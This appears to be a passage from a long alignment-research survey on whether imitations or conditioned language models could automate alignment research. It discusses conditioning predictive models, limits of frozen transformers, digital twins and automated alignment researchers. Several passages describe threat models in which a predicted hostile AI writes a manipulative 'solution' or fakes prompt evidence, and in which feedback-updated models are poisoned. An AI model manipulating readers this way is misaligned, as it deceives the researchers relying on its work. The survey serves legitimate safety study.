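Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search worked better when its candidate moves came from a network trained only on human moves than when they came from the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. They thought this was probably because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Good suggestions were enough because the program could test them by playing the game out to a win or loss.

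Reviewers of research cannot do that. If they were no better than Ought's judges, who rejected more than half of the true claims, they would probably reject the one excellent idea in a thousand.

### How far research resembles a game

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so many players choose the same one and a vote makes sense. If 1,000 researchers each wrote a plan for solving alignment, no two plans would be the same. With no majority plan to find, a low temperature would favour the most predictable wording at each point, and there is no obvious reason this would produce a better plan.

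Averaging is more promising for narrow questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a step in a proof is valid, and amplification would produce many of these. Whether voting improves the answers depends on why people get them wrong. If one reader makes a careless slip, most of the others probably won't repeat it. But when the evidence is spread out, as it was in Ought's film reviews, most of a thousand judges who each saw only a few quotations would miss it.

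Research also provides fewer examples to imitate than Go does. AlphaGo's network learned from 28.4 million positions. The hundred people in the earlier amplification example supply 25,000 days of work a year, so if each day counts as one example, they would need more than 1,100 years to provide that many. Keystrokes are far more plentiful, but most show little about why a researcher chose one experiment over another.

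The lack of a score also makes research harder to learn through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero could learn from 4.9 million games in three days because the rules determined the winner of each one. Nobody can grade millions of proposed alignment solutions that way. When work is this hard to judge, imitators might not fall as far behind reinforcement learning systems as they did in Go and StarCraft II.

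But much other work does have a score. A program passes or fails its tests, an attempt to break into a computer succeeds or fails, and a business makes or loses money. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train AIs that surpass people at these tasks while alignment research still depends on human judgment. This is a particular problem for Cohen's plan to use imitations as police. If hacking resembled Go, an imitation of skilled hackers would be weaker than the hackers, and would usually lose to a version trained further on successful attacks.

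The chess models' advantage is also more useful for some of the jobs proposed for imitations than for others. Amateur chess players often lose because of their worst move, so a model can gain hundreds of rating points by blundering less. Guarding a computer network is similar, because one careless mistake in a year of good work may let an intruder in. Solving alignment may depend much more on the best idea anyone has. A researcher who has a hundred ideas can succeed even if ninety-nine are wrong, as long as she recognises the one that works, and an imitation that made fewer careless mistakes would not necessarily be more likely to think of it.

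## Predicting the work of the best alignment researchers

Voting among many demonstrators removes careless mistakes, but it also removes ideas that only one person in a thousand would have. A developer who wants those ideas could try to imitate only the people who have them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving a language model the beginning of a document that only excellent alignment researchers would be likely to write, then letting the model predict the rest. This method doesn't require training a separate network for each researcher.

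### How a prompt selects an author

The same opening words could come from a textbook, a student essay or a joke, and each would continue differently. A good predictor therefore has to guess where a text came from. In simplified form, its prediction is

P(next words | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(next words | source, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the possible sources. Conditioning means choosing a prompt that makes the desired sources more probable. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to the view from a camera. A developer can show the model something the camera might have recorded, but cannot tell it a fact about the world. A title announcing a solution to alignment is evidence that somebody wrote the title, which is much weaker than evidence that somebody found a solution.

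Hubinger and colleagues tried this with versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, the research centre Christiano founded, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. They point out that they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution.

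Besides a title, a prompt can include evidence such as detailed reviews of the paper, news reports from reliable outlets, and signed statements from researchers who had checked the result. Developers could also label every training document with its date and web address, then ask the model for a post that will appear on a specialist forum in 2050. Without such labels, the model may just write what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2050.

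The method could be powerful because one answer could contain the results of a year of research. If a prompt describes a researcher starting a project and asks for her report a year later, an accurate prediction has to include whatever she would have discovered in between. But the model would have to make those discoveries itself, with the computation it uses to write the answer. It could do more of the work by writing out its reasoning first, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as predicting a human reasoner one step at a time. They see a serious drawback, because people break problems into steps that suit people, and different steps may be easier for a model.

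### How much one can safely ask for

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with chess. An exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Similarly, a model prompted for alignment research better than people are likely to produce may assign a high probability to an AI having written it, and so predict what that AI would write. If the predicted AI is hostile, the "solution" may be an attempt to manipulate the reader, and even a rough prediction of such a text could be dangerous.

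An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. The model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author being a top human expert, and 1 in a million to the author being a hostile AI that can write whatever the prompt calls for. The example assumes that no other author could write any of the documents in the table.

| What the prompt asks for | Chance that a top expert would write it | Resulting probability that the author is the hostile AI |
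|---|---|---|
| A very good paper | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| A major breakthrough | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A full solution | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers to ask for less. Asking for more than the model can do increases the risk without improving the work, so a developer could try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the answers no longer get better. They hope careful prompts could safely produce any work that a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. A group of 100 would have 500 researcher-years, compared with about 8,300 for the thousand uploads in their fast month. They think conditioning cannot be safe for work beyond what any human society could do. They hope the first models able to transform the world will still be below that limit and will help to align the next ones.

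One suggested prompt might give the imagined researchers more time by describing a world where a nuclear war has stopped AI development but some alignment researchers have survived and kept working. This makes a future hostile AI less likely, but cannot rule out that one already exists and has faked the evidence in the prompt.

Developers also can't simply feed each answer back in to get another year of research, because several years of progress appearing overnight would suggest that an AI was responsible. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this rules out most forms of amplification. Asking separate questions in parallel avoids the problem, but if each answer independently had a 0.1% chance of coming from an imagined hostile AI, a developer who asked a thousand questions should expect one such answer. Most of the plan's value therefore has to come from a fairly small number of excellent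 answers.

### One text in a thousand

It is hard to get excellent answers from a model that has learned from everybody, because research output is very unequal. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka observed that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*². If this held exactly and no author wrote more than 100 papers, 61% of authors would have written only one paper, and the 6% with ten or more would have written about 45% of all papers.

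The most cited work is even more concentrated. John Ioannidis and two colleagues reported in 2014 that fewer than 1% of about 15 million scientists had published every year from 1996 to 2011. This group accounted for 42% of all papers and 87% of those cited more than 1,000 times. These figures probably exaggerate differences in ability, since the head of a large laboratory may share credit for everything it publishes. Knowing that an author belongs to the group is also not enough to identify the most influential papers, because nearly all of the group's papers are much less influential than its best ones.

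A prompt has to overcome these odds. Imagine a million texts, of which 1,000 are by top experts, and a prompt that is 100 times likelier to come from a top expert than from anyone else. If it matched all 1,000 of the experts' texts, it would also match 9,990 of the other 999,000. The probability that a matching text is by a top expert is therefore

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

A well-calibrated model would continue the text like a weaker author about ten times out of eleven, even if it could imitate the expert perfectly, because a weaker author is more likely to have written it. Choosing the most likely continuation would usually make expert-level continuations even less likely.

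To raise the probability that the expert wrote the prompt to 50%, the prompt would need evidence 999 times as likely to appear in her writing as in other people's. Two independent clues, each 100 times as likely to appear in an expert's writing, would together raise the probability to 91%. But real clues overlap. Someone who copies the format of a leading laboratory's reports will probably copy its vocabulary too, so the second clue adds little. Too many impressive details may also lead the model to treat the prompt as made up, which is another problem Hubinger and colleagues discuss.

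Citation counts could be a convenient label for the best work, but *MIRAI* (2026) reports that little work has explored generating research ideas with the explicit aim of later academic impact. In a young field, citation counts would also favour whatever most researchers already believe.

A more direct solution is to train the model further on texts by chosen experts, which changes the base rate. Hubinger and colleagues count this as conditioning if it only selects among things the model could already predict. They warn that their safety arguments would not apply if further training turned the model into something other than a predictor. Another, practical difficulty is that a top expert may not have written very much.

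### Few papers and missing thoughts

*MirrorMind* (2025) tests how well AI can represent individual scientists, using 30 to 60 publications from each of 200 authors. Fifty papers of 8,000 words each would total 400,000 words, while the programmer in the keystroke example produced millions of recorded actions in one year.

A small number of examples might be enough if the model already has most of the necessary ability. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites findings that training on as few as 1,000 high-quality reasoning traces, which are written records of working through a problem, can greatly improve a model's mathematics. But traces used this way usually come from a stronger AI model, which can write out as many steps as the developer wants, whereas top researchers have not left a thousand such records each.

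A model may also not learn what makes an expert good from so few examples. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that training only on flawed reasoning traces worked nearly as well as the usual method of training on traces that lead to correct answers. Models also improved when they trained only on problems they could already solve. The paper concludes that models mainly learn a pattern of reasoning from the traces. That is encouraging for teaching a model to check its work or try another approach, but less so for copying a great researcher, whose advantage over a good one is presumably her judgment about particular problems. If a model learns about as much from wrong reasoning as from right reasoning, it is probably not learning much of that judgment.

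Published papers also leave out most of the thinking behind them, including the approaches an author tried and abandoned. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that training a reasoning model directly on experts' solutions makes its reasoning much worse. This is probably because experts skip steps a human reader can fill in and rarely show themselves going back to correct a mistake. The paper proposes having the model expand each solution into detailed reasoning with the help of a frozen copy of itself.

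*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary text, which it treats as a compressed record of the author's thinking. If X is the text and Z is the missing thought, then

P(Z, X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z)

The model learns to guess the thoughts behind a text, then trains on the text and the guessed thoughts together. This may well produce better reasoning, but many different thoughts could lead to the same text. A model that fills the gaps in a mathematician's proof might reach her result by valid steps without learning how she found it, or why she thought the theorem was worth trying to prove.

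An experiment on simpler decisions suggests that the difference matters. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to find formulas that explain how people choose between risky options. They based some formulas on people's choices alone and others on both the choices and recordings of people thinking aloud. Adding the recordings improved predictions of new choices and led to a different type of formula for 69.4% of participants. A finished research paper probably leaves more uncertainty about how someone thinks than choices between gambles do.

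Laboratories could ask experts to think aloud while they work. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes a collection of 1,346 such recordings from 236 people recruited online. The problems needed no special expertise, the typical transcript was 326 words long, and only 507 of the answers were correct. Similar recordings of leading alignment researchers would be much more valuable, but each researcher can produce them only as fast as they work, and much of what leads to an idea may never be put into words.

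### What copies of individuals get right

Researchers have tested conditioning language models on ordinary people by building "digital twins", models that answer questions as a particular person would. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a large social survey 86% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the twins would match about 69%.

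However, a model can score well by knowing what most people say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, separated this effect from knowledge of the individual in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833.

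| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no information about the individual achieved nearly 90% of the twins' improvement in accuracy over random answers. Adding that information helped predict who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation was still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's. The twins weren't very good at predicting whole groups either. Their average answers differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is about as inaccurate as a survey of ten people.

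*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) extends such doubts to Centaur, a model fine-tuned to simulate participants in psychology experiments, and shows that different language models can give substantially different answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) focuses more on making twins useful, but acknowledges that no set of inputs fully captures a person.

Unusual people seem especially hard to copy. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's social media posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. For people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other. Giving the models more text did not reliably help. These were older models, including GPT-4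 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may do better. But the base-rate calculation predicts this failure, and a top researcher is by definition at an extreme.

*MirrorMind*'s test is closer to research than a personality questionnaire is, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about what scientists have worked on and how they approach problems. A model could answer all of them without being able to write any scientist's next paper. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) examines how researchers approach new problems, using the introductions to their papers as evidence of their thinking. In its main example, the model understood the task but seemed to borrow specific methods from the researcher's earlier papers, while the researcher had applied a consistent way of abstracting and reasoning to different problems. An imitation that reuses old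 methods might produce a believable next paper, but making the AI transition safe may require a method nobody has used before.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Nothing so far shows that a predictor must be less capable than the people it predicts. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that it may need to be more capable. The internet probably has a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person can easily write a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting that line is given the product first and has to find its factors, which is extremely hard when the numbers are large.

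The same is true of more ordinary texts. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what happened in an experiment, while the model has to predict it. An essayist may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes along. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make, because predicting them requires working out both the right answer and how this person will miss it. Training can therefore keep rewarding better predictions long after the model has become more intelligent than anyone who wrote the text, so human level is not a natural stopping point for the model's internal computation.

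Imitating top researchers seems harder in one respect, because a model that has only seen an expert's papers cannot copy the months of thought behind the next one. To predict that paper's central idea, the model may have to find the idea itself. A model that could do this might be at least as capable as the expert, and developers would have no more reason to trust it than the perfect imitator that worried Yudkowsky in 2018.

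Perfect text prediction would take superhuman ability, but one commenter thought this told us little about the models people will actually build, because it doesn't show how much ability a model needs to predict text fairly well. As an analogy, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance, playing perfectly requires breaking the code, but winning a third of the time is easy. The same commenter thought that language models got much of their useful ability by copying the steps people write down, and expected AI to transform the world well before this stopped being true.

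Even if a predictor becomes superhuman internally, its writing need not show that skill. A perfect predictor of a weak chess player plays weak chess, however much it understands about the game. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about research, arguing that if nobody today could plausibly do a task, a model predicting today's texts will predict that nobody does it, even if the model itself could. Premise 1 of the usefulness ceiling is about how an imitator acts, so it can remain true when the network is much more capable than the person it imitates.

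Current models do not always keep their own abilities out of their imitations of people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models asked to reason like students were too coherent, wordy and confident. Some of a model's own ability may enter the output this way, but polish is not much help to a laboratory that needs new ideas.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's argument suggested a way to bring out more of the hidden skill. If the training data stated the winner before each chess game, a developer could begin a new game with the words "White wins" and let the model choose White's moves. It would then favour moves according to

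P(move | White wins) ∝ P(move) × P(White wins | move)

The second factor depends on how good the move is, which ordinary imitation ignores. The commenter thought this could produce superhuman play with a good enough predictor. But the base rate still matters. If the sacrifice that only one player in 1,000 sees always wins, and the safe move wins half the time, adding "White wins" raises the chance of the sacrifice from 0.1% to only 0.2%. Small improvements on every move could still add up over a whole game.

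Alignment papers aren't labeled by whether the work succeeded, and a model trained on papers that claim success would mostly learn how people write when they claim it.

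## An imitator that has to learn a new field

If making AI safe requires an idea nobody has had, no prompt can make a model imitate someone who already has it. The imitator would have to work on the problem for years, form new concepts, and then think with them. Steven Byrnes, who disputed Wyeth's hopes for imitation, argued in March 2026 that imitation learning cannot produce a system that does this, however well it copies what people already know.

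### A demonstrator that changes while it works

Byrnes's example is a deep Q network, a program that learns by reinforcement to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random parameters, or weights, and an update rule keeps changing them so that it plays better. Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next move over a million steps of this process. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

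Byrnes accepts that it is easy to copy a learner as it was at one moment, but he doubts that the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it used strategies its teacher had never shown it. The teacher would learn those strategies by repeatedly updating its weights. The transformer's weights are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads its context.

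An ideal imitator could learn a new field. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable program, would eventually find the program the teacher was running, including the rule by which it learns, and run it forward. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space and finds only the transformer that best matches the teacher. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out on real weights. Doing that means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

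Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics that people have already written about. He thinks they could not imitate Joe spending years building a field that appears nowhere in their training data. He allows that future models might reproduce what a whole population of geniuses would do in one minute, because people can't learn much in a minute.

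If he is right, running an imitation faster or for longer is a much weaker answer to the usefulness ceiling, because a frozen imitation could never build new concepts on its earlier work.

Byrnes doesn't claim that language models are stupid or cannot scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent continual learning sooner or later, but thinks it will come from code that updates weights. One commenter objected that the real obstacle is the transformer, since a transformer with frozen weights has the same limit however its developers trained it. Byrnes said he also believed this broader claim. On that view, reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation here only if it keeps changing the weights while the system works.

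### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes often proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with the subject and everything that depends on it removed. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. He strongly predicts that the model would fail.

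His main reason is that a transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A layer can use results from lower layers, including those for earlier tokens, but never from higher ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another in a single pass.

Linear algebra needs many such steps. For example, a textbook may define an eigenvector of a matrix A as a nonzero vector v for which

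Av = λv

for some number λ. A reader has to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector before this makes sense. A student who spent last week on multiplication can use what she learned then, but the frozen model has to work out multiplication and eigenvectors in the same pass. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has 100 layers and needs 20 to make sense of each new idea. It could understand an idea at the end of a chain of five, but not one at the end of a chain of ten.

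After producing a token, the model starts the next pass with the same weights. Byrnes says that it sees the textbook "with fresh eyes" every time, and that the textbook is still just as unintelligible.

Nobody had run this experiment when he described it, so he offered indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models do worse on unusual private code whose many interrelated parts appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but we would expect the spending even if models could learn well from context, because companies would still rather train a model on a textbook once than have it reread the book for every question.

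### Notes and stored activations

A commenter called Alex replied that a model can write notes to itself. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a result from the top layer of one pass can enter the bottom layer of the next. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million steps in sequence.

But very little information gets from the top back to the bottom each time. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, one token carries at most

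log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

At that rate, 10,000 tokens carry about 21 kilobytes, roughly a chapter of text, whereas a learning algorithm can adjust billions of weights.

Byrnes answers that the notes only make the textbook longer. If the model cannot understand the textbook in one pass, it will not understand its own notes either. He thinks it would fail just as badly with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix. A student understands her notes because her brain changed while she was writing them. If she could send them back to her past self, she would still have needed weeks to learn the subject.

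Byrnes grants that a model with notes could in principle carry out any computation by following rules it did not understand. Such a model, like Yudkowsky's workers who know only algebra, could not tell what its calculations were for.

Alex also argued that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. A transformer keeps some of its activations from earlier text, which later passes can use. After the model writes a clear explanation of a matrix, the activations stored at the final full stop might represent the new concept well enough for later passes to use it. Byrnes replied that the lower layers still have to start from scratch. He does not believe any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

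Alex finds it plausible that such a text exists for some near-future model. The model might learn to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, produce many of them, and notice when one fails. But Alex expects reinforcement learning to teach these skills, and is not sure that training on text alone would. So even if Alex is right, such explanations may help today's language models more than they help pure imitations.

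Another commenter found Byrnes's argument convincing but asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's output from the previous token. New concepts could then build up without being expressed in words. Byrnes agrees that a network with a large enough running memory could in principle imitate another algorithm's weight updates. He doubts that training would ever produce such a network, and expects that running it would take far too much compute.

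A small experiment in the comments suggests that imitation can sometimes capture a learning process. Its author trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a simple rule for learning which of several options gives the most reward. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. The rule only has to track how often each option has been tried and how much reward it has given, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an imitator could found a new field.

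The commenter glazgogabgolab cited a more ambitious study, in which a transformer trained on another program's learning history seemed to outperform that program. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then using the same strategy to win in five minutes. Byrnes would have learned how to beat the boss, but not how to learn. The commenter admitted misreading one of the study's graphs. Byrnes proposed ending the training data while the original program was still improving, to see whether the imitator would go on to surpass everything it had seen. He found no convincing example of this in the three such papers he had read.

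### How much new understanding research needs

Finally, Alex argued that AI research may need far fewer new concepts than linear algebra did. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already provide well-developed concepts, and many improvements in AI capabilities should require little beyond them.

Another commenter pointed out that ten years earlier, Byrnes's argument might have seemed to rule out models doing programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that a model does not have to learn anything new for these tasks. It may have seen two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a hundred years to read around the clock. Someone with that background could do the tasks by combining familiar ideas in new ways.

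This explanation is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test, because almost any success could be described afterwards as a new combination of old ideas. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem by specifying in advance what the model does not know.

If Alex is right about AI research, imitations might speed up the development of dangerous systems more than they speed up alignment. Suppose existing concepts are enough for 90% of capabilities work but only 50% of alignment work. If imitations did that work almost instantly and people did the rest at normal speed, capabilities research would go about ten times as fast and alignment research only about twice as fast. These percentages are invented, but alignment is the younger field and has less agreement about its basic concepts.

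Imitations that guard computer systems or review code may need few new concepts for a long time. They would start to struggle when an attacker used a method unlike anything in their training.

### Models that stop in 1930

For a fair test, researchers have to train a new model on old text rather than tell a modern model to forget linear algebra. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later text.

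In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also ask, following Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

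The test they ran was easier. They showed a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, to models trained on pre-1931 text, then gave the models 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that decoded the message.

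Models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, did far better. Byrnes would predict roughly this, but it is weak evidence for his view because the old-text models were small and saw a handful of examples instead of a textbook. Errors in scanned books also hold such models back. In controlled experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. The old-text models also improved slowly but steadily with scale, so a larger one might do much better.

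Later knowledge can also get into the training data by accident. Despite a filter, talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how surprising each event is to a model and whether the model can answer a question about it. A correct answer about something after the cut-off date suggests a leak. A leaked concept would be harder to detect, because a model might learn part of the idea of a matrix from many passages that never mention the word.

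GPT-1900 comes closer to a test of scientific discovery. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* has to explain why nineteenth-century physics cannot account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. But its developers used reinforcement learning to train it for this, so a success could not be credited to imitation alone. The card also lists 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text as the model's starting data, but according to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some later data. The Pre-1900 Only model can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three or four pages, so it could not take Byrnes's test with a whole textbook in its context.

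### Learning that changes the weights

If context is not enough, developers could let a system change its weights while it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia, because when a conversation ends, the models lose everything they learned in it. It argues that a remedy may be closer than researchers commonly assume.

*Cartridges* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a partial solution that trains the stored activations themselves. Normally a model fills this store by reading a document once. The method instead trains a smaller store in advance, so that the model responds much as it would with the whole document in its context. This supports Alex's view that activations and weights can play similar roles. But the training target is the model's own response to the document, so if the model could not understand a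 linear algebra textbook, it probably still would not understand it with the smaller store.

In the comments on Byrnes's argument, mishka pointed to work by the company Sakana AI, in which a second network almost instantly turns a document into a small set of weight changes. Byrnes thought this was cool but did not count it as real continual learning, which for him means acquiring new ways of understanding the world and then building more on top of them.

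A slower alternative is to let models take notes and train their successors on the results. *When Memories Get Good* imagines a model with a context of one million tokens. Each task takes up about 500,000 tokens and produces 1,000 tokens of notes. At that rate, the notes would fill the other half of the context after 500 tasks. The post argues that notes can give a model the information it needs, but that only the next generation will be more intelligent.

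An imitator might learn a new field in stages this way, with each generation trained to predict what the previous one wrote. Byrnes expects that a closed group of language models could not invent useful concepts and then train on them, though he treats this as a separate question from his main argument. When a commenter cited a new mathematics system as a reason for optimism, Byrnes replied that it relied on software that checks proofs. Most claims in alignment research have no such check, so a bad idea could pass from one generation to the next.

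### Byrnes and Wyeth on learning as a person learns

Byrnes had raised the problem with Wyeth earlier, in response to the plan for building an upload through imitation. He asked Wyeth to imagine training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, until it reached a rating of 2500. A transformer would learn from a record of AlphaZero's whole climb, then try to continue the climb to 3500 with its own weights frozen. A player rated 2500 would score about 0.3% against one rated 3500. Wyeth agreed that a transformer could not do this, but thought a future imitation learner could if it played about as many games as AlphaZero.

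Byrnes thought that pure imitation, without open-ended learning, would suffer a "horrific capability tax" that ruined Wyeth's plan. He also thought that a system with such learning added would no longer be a pure imitation, so the argument that pure imitation is safe would not cover it.

His example was a Pac-Man program trained to imitate people who are nice to the ghosts. If its developers then let it improve by maximising its score, it would soon stop being nice. Some developers already update models in a similar way. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has used reinforcement learning on data from its users to update a model as often as every five hours. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, warns that bad actors could also easily make a model racist if it updated every time a user gave feedback.

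Wyeth thought the plan would probably survive even if developers dropped the imitation step. It might then not scale past a certain point, but Wyeth thought it would still leave people with a much more tractable problem. Wyeth also denied that developers would have to add a different objective, because better imitation learning could copy how a person learns as well as what she does. The system would then change its own weights as it worked, using an update rule learned from her.

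Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if developers could define a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. They could then use imitation to find the one that matched a particular person. But if that were possible, he asked, why not run a million copies of the person at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety?

Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, partly because nobody has lived that long, so it is unclear what the person would do. Many copies working for shorter periods would be powerful, but probably much less capable than kinds of AI that are easier to build. Wyeth also wanted a plan for eventually going beyond human level.

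Even periods much shorter than 1,000 years would be hard to learn from. To copy how a researcher's understanding grows over a year, developers need records of whole years, which are far scarcer than records of single days. Two update rules might fit such records equally well and still produce very different researchers after a decade. An imitation running at 100 times human speed would cover that decade in about five weeks, but developers would have to wait ten years to see whether the real researcher developed the same way.

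## The automated alignment researchers of 2026

By the summer of 2026, developers were already giving parts of alignment research to AI agents, though these agents do not learn as a researcher does. The agents are language models that can run programs and take many steps on their own. None of them imitates a particular person, and all were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. But their work tests an assumption behind most of the plans so far, that a large amount of roughly human-level research labour would help with alignment.

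### From Leike's product to Carlsmith's

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than people and try more things in parallel. Human researchers would not need fundamentally new ideas of their own either. Leike found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one, so he hoped they could pick the best of a hundred suggestions, or of a million. He acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up the rest of AI research even more.

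A year later, Leike and Ilya Sutskever were leading a new OpenAI team that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the plan was still to work out how to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher first, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a higher standard in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which requires an alignment MVP to perform all the cognitive tasks involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A system that only wrote experimental code could meet Leike's definition by making researchers faster, but not Carlsmith's.

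Carlsmith argues for aiming at an MVP mostly by comparing it with having people do all the work. Building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can also build an MVP. They could then use the MVP to help build the superintelligence, probably much faster. If people cannot build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they might still be able to build an MVP that can help them do it.

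The usefulness ceiling does not rule this plan out, because an MVP only has to match the people it would replace. But Carlsmith treats it as a real possibility that no amount of top-human-level research would be enough, even if the researchers built somewhat more capable assistants along the way. The plan would then fail, and people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or turn to enhanced human labour such as uploads. Carlsmith also worries about the more ordinary possibility that an MVP arrives but nobody gives it enough time or computing power.

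### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith expects much of the difficulty to be in telling good research from bad, and divides research by how people do this. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether some measurement improved. In "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of doing this. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle disputes, so people have to judge it by thinking about it, and their record of doing that is much weaker.

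Some questions in alignment can be answered by measurement, such as whether a new training method makes a model lie less often on a given test. The question of whether any test on today's models could reveal what a far more intelligent model intends is largely conceptual, and experts may disagree about it for years. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) recalls that people in 2021 found it hard to tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how fast AI would take off.

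Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical alignment research will help with conceptual research. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on evaluation. For example, they could give a judge work whose quality the experimenters know, let AI assistants point out its flaws, and measure whether the judge becomes more accurate. They could also study whether a model that is honest on questions people can check stays honest on harder ones. People could then evaluate conceptual research with the methods that worked.

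This argument depends on work at the border between what people can check and what they cannot. Carlsmith calls it an open question how far assisted judging can go, and doubts that it would let average workers from an online task site evaluate new research in string theory. The border is also not always clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent testing a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. Even a table of measurements can therefore rest on many unchecked judgments.

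### Ten alignment failures with a score

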